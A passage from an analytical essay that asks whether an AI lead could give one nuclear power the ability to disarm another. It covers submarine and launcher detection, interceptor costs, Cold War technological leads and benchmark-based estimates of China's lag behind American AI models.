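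In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez is even more dismissive. He found that only one of the new technologies he examined, AI processing of passive sonar (listening for a submarine's own noise), would improve detection, and only gradually.

Stefanick and Pimpale disagree largely about whether one side will gain a large lead. Stefanick expects sensors and data processing to advance in parallel on both sides. This in effect assumes near-parity, so his forecast is weak evidence that Chinese submarines would survive a large American lead. Pimpale grants that the sceptics may be right about technology in general, but expects AI to put one side many years ahead of the other. No lead in software would let a country find a submarine whose wake is too faint to distinguish from ordinary waves, but a modest lead might be enough if the wake is clear.

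### Finding the trucks

Mobile launchers are much easier to see than submarines. Commercial radar satellites can already image moving vehicles of that size, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of a tracking constellation in 2028. A radar satellite now passes over a given region about every 30 minutes, so crews can move launchers between shelters in the gaps. A denser constellation would remove those gaps. Pimpale thinks a country could build one today without any advantage in AI, so the size of an AI lead hardly matters for this requirement.

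But hiding the trucks is also easy. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, just as the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and a layer of opaque fabric blocks cameras. The defender could cover a few hundred miles of remote government road and add dummy trucks that drive around like real ones. Pimpale estimates that this would take weeks to months. The launchers would be very exposed during that time, so he thinks an attacker would gain a lot by building its satellites in secret.

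### Cheaper engineers and cheaper interceptors

The attacker has to shoot down whatever its first strike misses, and one surviving submarine could launch dozens of warheads. The American system for defending the whole country has 44 ground-based interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each of eleven warheads would use them all, and even if every shot were independent, there would be more than one chance in three that at least one warhead got through.

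The cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping one more missile divided by the cost of adding it, has kept governments from simply building more interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so every dollar spent on missiles forces the other side to spend ten on defence. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would fall from ten to a tenth, and the side with the defences could outbuild the side with the missiles.

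He thinks this is possible because aerospace manufacturing is largely office work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of making and launching rockets. If AI did all the research, administration and sales work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, direct costs would also have to fall by 68 to 80 per cent, even though they include welding and raw materials.

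Some of these costs would fall, because the parts these companies buy are also expensive mainly for their engineering. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components cost perhaps a few thousand. But these savings seem unlikely to produce the hundredfold reduction in the illustration. Pimpale's detailed estimate for a ground-based interceptor is a smaller reduction, from $70 million to about $3 million. Its silo costs another $21 million, which AI would barely reduce, so several interceptors would have to share one.

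The ratio also depends on the rival's costs staying the same. A follower eight months behind would have equally cheap engineers eight months later, and its missiles would become cheaper too. The leader's advantage would then be whatever it had built at the lower price in those eight months. If the follower never caught up, the advantage would persist and the leader could keep outspending it.

### How many interceptors stop one missile

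The most ambitious part of Pimpale's plan is a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They would hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the engines are still burning and before the missile releases its warheads and decoys. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the idea to a US Air Force programme of 1961. Brilliant Pebbles, a plan from the 1980s, originally called for 10,000 interceptors. No such weapon exists yet (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026).

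The numbers are large because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and at any moment nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the world. Putting more interceptors on each satellite does not solve this because, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs* explains, if one is out of range, so are the others. Pimpale assumes that it takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit to stop a single missile, and therefore 100,000 to stop ten fired from the same place, which a submarine could do in about ten minutes.

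*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a lower number, more than 1,600 interceptors for one Hwasong-18, North Korea's solid-fuel intercontinental missile. The figure probably comes from a study of boost-phase defence that the American Physical Society published in July 2003. According to Hitchens (2003), the study found that a bare-minimum system in orbit would need at least 1,600 interceptors, even on assumptions that the physicists called "extremely optimistic". Supporters of such a system were then claiming that 300 to 600 would be enough, at a cost of $50 billion.

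In a technical supplement to a report, the American Physical Society (2025) based its model of North Korea's Hwasong-18 on a solid-fuel missile from the 2003 study, with engines that burn for 170 seconds. So the figure of 1,600 seems to be a minimum that physicists calculated two decades ago for a generic solid-fuel missile.

Burn time matters a great deal. The longer the engines burn, the farther an interceptor can travel to reach the missile, and the area it can cover grows with the square of that distance. Roughly, then, the number of interceptors needed is proportional to

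*n* / *t*²,

where *n* is the number of missiles fired together from one place and *t* is the time available to reach them. The Hwasong-15, an older liquid-fuel missile, burns for 289 seconds. By this rule the Hwasong-18 needs almost three times as many interceptors, and more once we subtract the time taken to detect the launch. A rival that cut the burn to 120 seconds would double the number again. Faster interceptors can make up some of the difference, but better software can only shorten the delay before they set off.

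Pimpale estimates that the 100,000 interceptors would cost about $20 billion, split evenly between launch and manufacture. Each weighs about a tonne. SpaceX's Starship might carry them to orbit for $100 a kilogram, and he guesses that with AI each would cost $100,000 to build. At today's launch price of around $1,600 a kilogram, launch alone would cost $160 billion. At the price that American auditors reported for Brilliant Pebbles in 1988, adjusted for inflation, building the interceptors would cost $88 billion to $147 billion. Without either saving, the total is between $250 billion and $310 billion, not counting replacements for satellites that fall out of orbit. Analysts cited in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) think that interceptors account for most of the cost of such a system. If so, the saving from AI matters more than the saving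 from cheaper rockets.

The cost-exchange ratio looks much worse for a defender using orbital interceptors than it does in Pimpale's illustration. He assumes that every extra missile a submarine can fire in quick succession requires another 10,000 interceptors, which would cost $2 billion at his prices. At 1,600 interceptors per missile, the cost would still be $320 million, against $1 million for the missile. His best answer is that the constellation only has to stop the missiles that survive the first strike, and the victim can't choose which ones survive. But he counts 10 to 20 missiles per submarine, so a constellation built for ten could run out of interceptors partway through one submarine's salvo. He relies on ground-based interceptors to catch the rest, and thinks improved ones could handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each.

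The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) is far more pessimistic about a similar problem, defending the United States against one North Korean missile or ten fired in rapid succession. Ten is about what a submarine missed in a disarming strike might fire. The physicists expect American defences to remain poor against such attacks for the next 15 years. They left out missiles with several warheads, which Chinese submarines might well carry.

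### How long construction takes

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build the capability for a disarming strike. He expects satellites to take at least a year or two, even with AI doing most of the design. Submarine surveillance would take two to four years, mainly because of the satellites, and missile defence three to five. A country could work on them all at once, so the slowest one determines the total. If the plan would not work without missile defence, as he believes, the low end should be three years. Two years would be enough only for an attacker willing to rely on finding the submarines and to strike with weak defences.

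These are judgements about how much AI would speed up familiar kinds of project. Their main weakness, which Pimpale acknowledges, is that AI may be good at designing an interceptor, but mass production depends heavily on unwritten knowledge that a model would have trouble learning. To build 100,000 interceptors in three years, factories would need to make about 90 a day. If each rocket carried 100 tonnes, there would have to be nearly one launch a day throughout that period. Armed forces may also be slow to adopt new systems, which would lengthen the build time further.

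Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is the closest real project. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports the schedule that General Michael Guetlein, the head of the programme, described in September 2026. The Pentagon intends to link existing defences by 2028 to protect against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or a strike by a "rogue" state, and to add newer technologies, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers, by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Full production would come later, if Guetlein's office decides the interceptors are feasible.

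Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2026 that a system able to do everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it. A shortage of money may also delay the work. In August, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (Novelly, 2026) reported Guetlein's appeal. In November, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a Republican-led committee had cut the latest request. The programme's deputy director argued that month that the stopgap budget then in force was not slowing the work, which he said was continuing with money already committed (*CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*,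 DefenseScoop, 2026).

Golden Dome's schedule allows ten years from Trump's order to completion, at least twice as long as Pimpale's upper estimate for missile defence. The system would probably have thousands of interceptors in orbit, far fewer than his 100,000. The comparison does not refute his estimate, because Golden Dome depends on yearly budgets and ordinary contracts, while he is describing the mid-2030s, when he expects AI to do most engineering work. But for his upper estimate to be right, AI would have to make construction at least twice as fast as Golden Dome's schedule, on a much larger project.

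### Eight months behind

Suppose the leader has good enough AI at month 0 and fields a disarming capability between month 24 and month 60, in line with Pimpale's estimate. The follower gets equally good AI at month 8, a slightly longer lag than most estimates of the present gap. It then has between 16 and 52 months to make its forces safe. The table shows what it could finish if it did nothing until month 8.

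| Measure | Time needed | Finished by | Before month 24? | Before month 60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep more trucks and submarines on patrol | 1 month | Month 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Mesh tunnels and decoy trucks | up to 6 months | Month 14 | Yes | Yes |
| Mount stored warheads on missiles | 12 months | Month 20 | Yes | Yes |
| New satellites | 1 to 2 years | Months 20 to 32 | Perhaps | Yes |
| New submarines, designed with AI | 5 to 7 years | Months 68 to 92 | No | No |
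| New submarines, at the present American pace | 11 years | Month 140 | No | No |

*The times for satellites and AI-designed submarines are Pimpale's; the six months for tunnels is a cautious reading of "weeks to months". The times for patrols and warheads are assumptions.*

Higher alert is the quickest measure and may be the most valuable, because most of the force would no longer be in garrison or in port when an attack came. It also raises the risk of accidents and false alarms. Adding warheads could also be fairly quick for China if, as Kristensen's estimate implies, it keeps most of its warheads in storage and only has to mount them.

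New submarines take far too long to build. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class boat, the next American missile submarine, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. They doubt that a country could stay ahead of AI-assisted rivals at that pace, and would rather have many kinds of weapon ready, including some that the United States developed but never deployed. Pimpale considers one extreme version, bombs designed for maximum fallout that the victim would set off on its own soil. A country could design them quickly and would need no missiles to deliver them. But most of the fallout would land in the victim's own country, and the United States and China are far apart.

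Changing the lead in this example makes little difference to several of the follower's countermeasures. Even if the lead were three years instead of eight months, a follower that noticed the satellites going up in month 12 could have tunnels and decoys in place by month 18, because neither requires advanced AI. If there were no lead, but the follower's existing submarines became easy to find and only a new design would do, the new boats would not arrive before month 60, even with AI doing the design. If the leader fielded its system in month 24, the follower's submarines would be vulnerable for at least three years, or for nine if the new boats were built at the Columbia's pace. An eight-month lead would add eight months to either figure.

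No single minimum lead therefore covers all six requirements, which is a problem for premise 1 as it stands. A follower with no advanced AI might keep its trucks safe if it reacted promptly. Parity might not be enough to protect its submarines if detection became easy. But the follower could protect its existing boats with decoys, new patrol areas and sensors in its home waters, which would take much less time than replacing them.

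All this assumes that the follower notices the danger. It could hardly miss a constellation of interceptors, and lidar satellites would also look suspicious, because their main use is finding submarines. China objected strongly even to THAAD, an American missile defence battery in South Korea, on the grounds that its radar might help tell Chinese warheads from decoys. But Pimpale suggests that the United States might secretly adapt Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, to work as a radar, and China might do the same with its own network, Qianfan. If the follower discovered this in month 22 and took six months to build tunnels, its trucks would be exposed from month 24 to month 28. An attacker would still have to strike without having tested the whole plan, and doubt about success might stop it.

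### The leader's next move

The table leaves out any work the leader does after fielding its system, but Pimpale expects it to keep looking for ways around each countermeasure. In his most detailed example, the follower covers its trucks' roads with mesh, and the leader launches lidar satellites that can detect engine exhaust seeping through it. The follower then has to seal and ventilate these mesh tunnels, or redesign the launchers to run on electric power from a rail. Eventually its cheap mobile force becomes an expensive network of fixed shelters, much like the ones the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned.

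Each of these rounds has its own timetable. Say the leader needs *c* months to field a new counter once its AI has found it. The follower's AI finds the same idea *L* months later, where *L* is the lead, and the follower then needs *d* months to build an answer. It is exposed during that round if

*L* + *d* > *c*.

A new satellite system might take 18 months to build and a cheap countermeasure six. A follower eight months behind would have the countermeasure ready after 14 months, four months before the satellites. If the countermeasure is a sealed tunnel network that takes two years, it would be ready after 32 months, leaving the follower exposed for 14. So on Pimpale's own figures the follower can probably cope with the early rounds, but later ones would favour the leader because the countermeasures become bigger construction projects. China may be better placed than most followers because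 it has a larger industrial base than the United States.

Software-only rounds are harder for the follower. If the leader could identify decoys by improving the program that analyses its satellite images, it might need only three months. If the follower had the same eight-month lag and needed six months to respond, it would be exposed for 11 months, and the leader could start another round before the first had ended. The leader's advantage in hardware has a limit, because Pimpale accepts that even unlimited AI would stop speeding up research once people could not run the physical experiments any faster.

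He also accepts that when the gap is small, countermeasures can delay a disarming strike or make it much less likely. His main worry is a lead that grows from one round to the next. If the lead is eight months, the follower finishes its countermeasure four months before the leader completes the satellite system, which takes 18 months to build. If the lead is two years, the follower is exposed for a year, even if its countermeasure is still cheap and takes only six months to build.

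## What past technological leads between nuclear rivals achieved

Estimates like Pimpale's concern weapons that nobody has built, but the Cold War provides a record of real leads. Between 1945 and the 1980s the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in one nuclear technology after another, usually by several years, and it never attempted a disarming strike. This would support premise 1 of the near-parity claim, and suggest that the minimum lead is very large, only if the American leads were too small to make such a strike possible. A strike may instead have been possible but too risky for any president to order.

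| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| First test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| First patrol by a submarine with 16 missiles it could fire underwater | November 1960 | 1969 | 9 years |
| First missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | about 1975 | 5 years |
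| Submarines quiet enough to be hard to follow | early 1960s | early 1980s | about 20 years |

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States had its widest nuclear lead over the Soviet Union before 1949, when there was no Soviet nuclear force to disarm. American leaders had to decide whether to use their monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building one. Their stockpile was small, with nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in 1948. Each bomb took a large team about two days to assemble, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. The Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed some 27 million of its people, so nobody could be confident that 50 bombs would make it surrender. Some Americans still argued for a preventive war, but the Truman administration rejected the idea. The monopoly ended in 1949, the year the stockpile reached about 170 bombs.

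Espionage shortened the American lead in atomic weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet project one or two years. It could not save much more, because a stolen design saves only the time needed for design work, and the slowest jobs were finding uranium and building the reactors and chemical plants that turned it into plutonium.

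The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953, but it took place in August 1949. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters. Some senior officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw more evidence.

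The hydrogen bomb gave the United States a shorter lead. Its first hydrogen device weighed about 80 tons with its refrigeration equipment, and no aircraft could have dropped it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion and that an aircraft could carry. American forces had usable hydrogen bombs from 1954, a practical lead of under two years over the Soviet two-stage design. Bigger explosions made it easier to wreck an airfield with one bomb, but they also made any surviving Soviet bomb far more destructive, which helped the weaker side as much as the stronger.

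### The best opportunity

The United States' best chance to disarm the Soviet Union, if it ever had a real one, was probably in the 1950s and early 1960s. Soviet missile technology was not far behind at the time. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States had flown one successfully over its full range. Many Americans feared a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, but the Soviet Union had built very few missiles. The American Prospect (1994) reports that a 1961 intelligence estimate found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, all on low alert at one test site. The United States had 185, and more than 3,400 deliverable bombs. This superiority came mostly from producing more weapons and owed little to a lead in missile technology.

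The official war plan for that period, SIOP-62, was a very blunt way to use the lead. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives estimates of 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths. Planners wanted as much as 97 per cent assurance of destroying each of the first 200 aim points. Even at 97 per cent, about six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be about 1 in 440 if the outcomes were independent. Not every aim point was a nuclear base, but these are poor odds for an attacker that must not miss.

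In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed a small, well-coordinated surprise strike on Soviet intercontinental forces to replace the opening attack in SIOP-62, the U.S. nuclear war plan. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he objected that SIOP-62 was essentially a plan for responding to a Soviet attack, and that the size of the response depended on how much warning the United States received. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his senior aides briefly considered proposals for a limited first strike in case the crisis turned violent.

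They had good reasons to drop the idea. A few Soviet bombers or missiles might have survived, and the Soviet Union also had a few hundred shorter-range missiles that could reach Western Europe. That July, Kennedy had heard a briefing from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group that estimated the results of a nuclear war. The estimated death tolls prompted him to remark, "And we call ourselves the human race." The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) shows that the group projected in its early studies that the United States would prevail, but described a "nuclear stalemate" in its final report.

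The Soviet Union closed this window mainly by building more missiles and putting them in silos. RAND's *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, a study for the US Air Force, found that planned American forces could destroy a large fraction of the Soviet missiles at fixed sites. But that required bombers, which take hours to arrive, and even a substantially larger American missile force would have left many hardened missiles intact. Lieber and Press, who usually think disarming strikes are feasible, agree in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that such a strike had become impossible by the mid-1960s.

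Moscow also tried a short cut in 1962 by sending medium-range missiles, which it had in quantity, to Cuba, where they could reach the United States. Historians disagree about how much Khrushchev wanted to correct the nuclear balance and how much he wanted to protect Cuba. If the balance was an important motive, the fastest Soviet response to the American lead in this period also caused the period's most dangerous crisis. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) describes interviews with Soviet generals and officials, who consistently feared an American first strike during a crisis.

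### More warheads, better aim

From 1970 the United States deployed missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at separate targets, a technique known as MIRV. It favours whoever fires first. If each side has 100 missiles with three warheads each, an attacker can use 67 to send two warheads at every enemy silo and still have 33 missiles left.

The Soviet Union matched the technique in about five years and then put it on larger missiles that carried more warheads. By the end of the 1970s, Americans worried that their own silos were exposed. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, recounts how advocates of new American missiles warned that the danger would last from the early 1980s until those missiles entered service later in the decade. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks no such window existed. American submarines and bombers would have survived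 even if the silos had been lost. Still, within ten years a technique that the United States introduced had become a threat to its own forces. Leitenberg (2026) makes the related point that the technical and tactical limits on counterforce held back Soviet attacks on silos as well as American ones.

Accuracy was the main limit. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of their research, Lieber and Press calculate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and would now have about 90 per cent. If *p* is that chance and the attacker sends *n* warheads, each of which succeeds or fails independently, a silo survives with probability

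(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Two warheads on each of 200 silos would leave about 166 silos intact at the 1985 figure and two at the modern one. To leave only two in 1985, an attacker would have needed 49 warheads for every silo, or 9,800 in all, and debris from the early explosions would have wrecked many of the warheads that arrived later. With modern accuracy, the chance of destroying all 200 silos is about 13 per cent with two warheads each and 82 per cent with three.

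Land-based missiles were more accurate than submarine missiles in the 1980s, and the new MX was the most accurate of all. According to Pimpale, a secret 1983 study indicated that it might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos under generous assumptions. He does not name the study or list the assumptions, but they must have included the number of missiles. Aiming two warheads at each silo would have taken 2,796 warheads, or 280 MX missiles carrying ten each. The United States eventually deployed 50, whose 500 warheads could have hit fewer than half the silos. From 1985, the Soviet Union also put some of its new missiles on trucks, and accuracy alone was no help against those.

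### Following the submarines

The longest American lead was under water. The first modern Soviet missile submarines, which Americans called Yankees, carried missiles with a range of only about 1,300 nautical miles, so they had to cross the ocean to threaten the United States. The Naval Submarine League dates their patrols off the east coast from 1969 and off the west coast from 1971. To reach the Atlantic they had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had laid a line of underwater microphones called SOSUS. The microphones gave a rough position, which aircraft and attack submarines used to find and follow them. In 1978 the USS *Batfish* followed one Yankee in the Atlantic for weeks.

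Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) argues that most analysts have badly underestimated this effort, and that second-strike forces were far more vulnerable than the standard view holds. In the 1980s, when longer-range missiles let Soviet submarines stay close to home, the US Navy tracked them by towing microphone arrays behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. A mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Lieber and Press likewise state that for parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

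This is strong evidence that the tracking was good, but weaker evidence that it was complete. The commander spoke only for the Pacific, and about his own service's success. *Article Review 41* (Ross 2015) praises Long and Green's research but predicts that sceptics will object to how often they write "likely", "could have" and "suggestive". The Submarine Force Museum records that some Soviet boats reached the Atlantic and Pacific undetected, and that American submarines sometimes lost boats they were following. In October 1986 the USS *Augusta* reportedly collided with a Soviet missile submarine while trailing a Soviet attack submarine.

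Soviet missile submarines would also have been harder to track in a crisis than in peacetime. The Soviet navy kept most of its roughly 60 missile boats in port and planned to send them out together when a crisis began. Many of the American attack submarines that would have had to follow them were in harbour or needed elsewhere. The missile boats would have gone to "bastions", defended waters near the Soviet coast that ice covers for much of the year. A U.S. Naval Institute (1985) essay claimed that American submarines could enter these bastions "at will", but the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III* describes the Arctic as a poor place to hunt, even for American boats designed to work under ice.

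Soviet leaders learned how easily their submarines could be found partly through John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who sold them secrets for nearly 18 years before his arrest in 1985. The War Horse credits his spying with changing the balance. Even with his information, the Soviet navy needed more than a decade to design and build quieter attack submarines. These entered service in the early 1980s, and American crews could track them only at much shorter ranges. Before Walker's information arrived, and perhaps for some time after, Soviet commanders relied on submarines that were much easier to find than they believed.

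### Was there a second American window?

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia's forces decayed while American weapons kept improving. Lieber and Press (2006) concluded in *The End of MAD* that the United States was on the verge of being able to disarm both Russia and China, a condition they called nuclear primacy. Pimpale's counts of Russian targets and warheads come from Lieber and Press's model, which assumed that Russia's submarines were in port, its missile trucks in garrison and its bombers on a few runways. It also assumed that the United States could put its own forces on full alert without Russia noticing, and that no Russian missile would leave its silo before the first warheads landed. Lieber and Press thought a strike on an alerted Russia would probably fail.

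*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) disputed the claim that the United States had gained nuclear primacy. In it, James Wirtz argued that the assumptions behind the claim decided the result, and that the same advantages would have given Russia primacy over the United States. He also pointed out that a rival's forces are exposed in calm periods, when no president has a reason to start a nuclear war. In a crisis a president might have a reason, but by then the rival would have sent out its trucks and submarines. Wirtz noted that if 100 one-megaton warheads survived and Russia aimed them at American cities, they could promptly kill 25 to 66 million people. A U.S. first strike would also use up almost the whole American arsenal, leaving the United States weaker for a time than Britain, France or China.

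Tom Sauer thought that a single accurate and invulnerable weapon would be enough to deter. He cited China, which had lived with a huge American advantage since the mid-1960s and then had 80 to 130 warheads, about 30 of which could reach another continent. Lieber and Press replied that none of the three letters disputed their finding that the strike could work. Podvig did dispute some of the facts behind it. He wrote in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Open to question* (2006) that Russia's new Topol-M missile had failed only one of 15 flight tests, and that Russia was retiring old missiles because it did not need them, not because they were unreliable. *New Era or New Error* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019) contains a similar technical objection to the later argument about sensors, that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American submarines vulnerable.

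If the United States never sought nuclear primacy, its record tells us little about whether it could have disarmed its rivals. Blair and Chen (2006) treat the claim that it deliberately sought this capability as the most controversial part of Lieber and Press's thesis. Sauer attributed the size of the arsenal to bureaucratic politics. Lieber and Press later strengthened their claim, arguing that Washington pursues the ability to defeat enemy nuclear forces through missile defence, submarine hunting, cyberattack and conventional strikes as well as nuclear weapons.

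Events since 2006 fit Lieber and Press's account of the technology better than their forecast that the balance would keep moving in America's favour. Russia has rebuilt its warning radars, which now cover all its borders. China has built far more warheads and silos and has moved towards launch on warning. Both countries had years to make these changes, and neither needed to match American accuracy. Lieber and Press accept that many countries could make their forces much safer with enough time and motivation.

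### Impossible or unattractive

The reasons no disarming strike took place differ from case to case. In the late 1940s the United States had too few bombs to win such a war quickly. In 1961 it could probably have destroyed most of the Soviet weapons able to reach its territory, but its leaders chose not to try. American officials also considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. Pimpale notes that some scholars think China had no credible deterrent against the United States until about 2010. If they are right, the United States may have had the option of a disarming strike for over 40 years and never used it.

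In the 1970s and 1980s a disarming strike on the Soviet Union was probably impossible, mainly because American technological leads came at different times rather than because any one of them was too small. American submarine hunters were at their best from about 1969 to the early 1980s, when American warheads were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos. By the time accurate missiles arrived, in the second half of the 1980s, Soviet submarines were quieter and some Soviet missiles were on trucks. The United States also had no missile defence that could have stopped the surviving missiles. Unlike earlier nuclear technologies, AI might improve accuracy, tracking and missile defence at the same time.

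A lead of three to five years in a single weapon never ended mutual nuclear vulnerability, and neither did a lead of about twenty years in quiet submarines. These cases do not establish how many years would be enough. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition was far ahead of Iraq in almost every military technology but still had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's truck-mounted mobile missiles.

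The Cold War may be a poor guide to an AI gap because both sides developed weapons slowly. The Soviet Union took more than a decade to build quieter submarines, but the United States took about as long to make its missiles accurate, so the Soviet delay was not fatal. If AI had made American missile development four times as fast, work that ran from about 1970 to 1986 would have finished in 1974, and the United States could then have threatened both Soviet silos and submarines for seven or eight years. If the Soviet Union had also sped up fourfold, its quieter submarines would have arrived in about 1972, and the United States would not have had that period.

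The near-parity claim relies on that second case, which requires shipyards to speed up as much as missile laboratories. Pimpale's own estimates for new submarines imply that this work would go only about twice as fast. At that rate the quieter boats would have come in 1975 or 1976, leaving the Soviet Union exposed for a year or two even with equally good AI. A quicker response, such as sending more boats to sea or moving missiles onto trucks, might have protected it in the meantime. But the Soviet Union would have had to know that it needed one, and it learned this about its submarines only through a spy.

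## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Analysts infer the American lead over China in AI from benchmark scores because AI has no equivalent of the first nuclear tests, whose dates give a clear measure of the Soviet lag. Developers release new models every few weeks, and a new model may beat its rivals at some tasks and lose to them at others. Premise 2 of the near-parity claim holds that the American lead is smaller than a disarming capability would require. Estimates from 2026 put the lead at anywhere from about six weeks to ten months. Much of the disagreement arises because analysts chose different benchmarks and converted scores into time in different ways.

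### From scores to months

A benchmark is a set of tasks with checkable answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it solves. Averaging scores across benchmarks is misleading, because some are much harder than others and few models have taken them all. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gets round this by estimating the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. In its simplest form,

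odds of success = ability ÷ difficulty,

where the odds are the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it.

We can compare two models that took different tests if a third model took both. Suppose an old model solves half the tasks on an easy test and a fifth of those on a hard one, so its odds of success are 1 and ¼. If odds equal ability divided by difficulty, and we set the old model's ability at 1, the easy test has a difficulty of 1 and the hard test a difficulty of 4. A Chinese model that solves 75 per cent of the easy test has odds of 3, and therefore an ability of 3. An American model that solves 60 per cent of the hard test has odds of 1.5, and therefore an ability of 6. The American model has twice the ability of the Chinese one despite its lower score.

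The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, fitted this formula to a larger set of 16 benchmarks and 35 models in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). It expressed ability in points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a given task. Epoch AI's similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), also accounts for scores rising more steeply with ability on some benchmarks than on others. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, came out. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without that feature at 6 points a year.

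An analyst can convert a gap in points into months by measuring the time since the leader first beat the follower's current best score. In late May 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data was Kimi K2.6, from China's Moonshot, with 151.6 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release in November 2025. By this strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was about six months behind.

Epoch AI's own headline figure is lower because its rule is more lenient. It repeatedly resamples the benchmark results, refits the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This gives an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. On the same data, requiring a strictly higher score raises the average to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is about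 seven months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Model scores change as new results come in. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI reported that no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, released that April. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, then scored 144.6 against o3's 146.8. By May 2026 the estimates were 146.5 and 147.3. Epoch AI treats models within one point as equal when it compares the two countries, so on the later figures DeepSeek-V3.2 had matched o3. That revision alone would shorten the December gap by roughly two to four months.

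### Seven months on average

The longest series, from Epoch AI, covers every day since 2023 on which both countries had a model to compare. Every model at the frontier in that period was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was widest, at 14 months, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and it was never less than four months.

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models are lower. In October 2025, it put their average lag behind the best closed models at three months, or about 7 points. The best open-weight models early in that period were not Chinese, so this does not mean that China had halved its lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calculated the lag for all open-weight models and then for Chinese ones alone. The results were almost the same from July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but the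 Chinese lag was notably larger before that. Since nearly all the leading Chinese models are now open-weight, the lag of open-weight models is a fair guide to China's.

Even if the average lag had stayed constant, the capability gap would have widened, because progress has sped up. A seven-month lag is worth 3.5 index points when models gain 6 points a year, and about 8 when they gain 14. The same applies to practical work. The length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person, has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader's, and a model eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long.

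### Tests the developer has not seen

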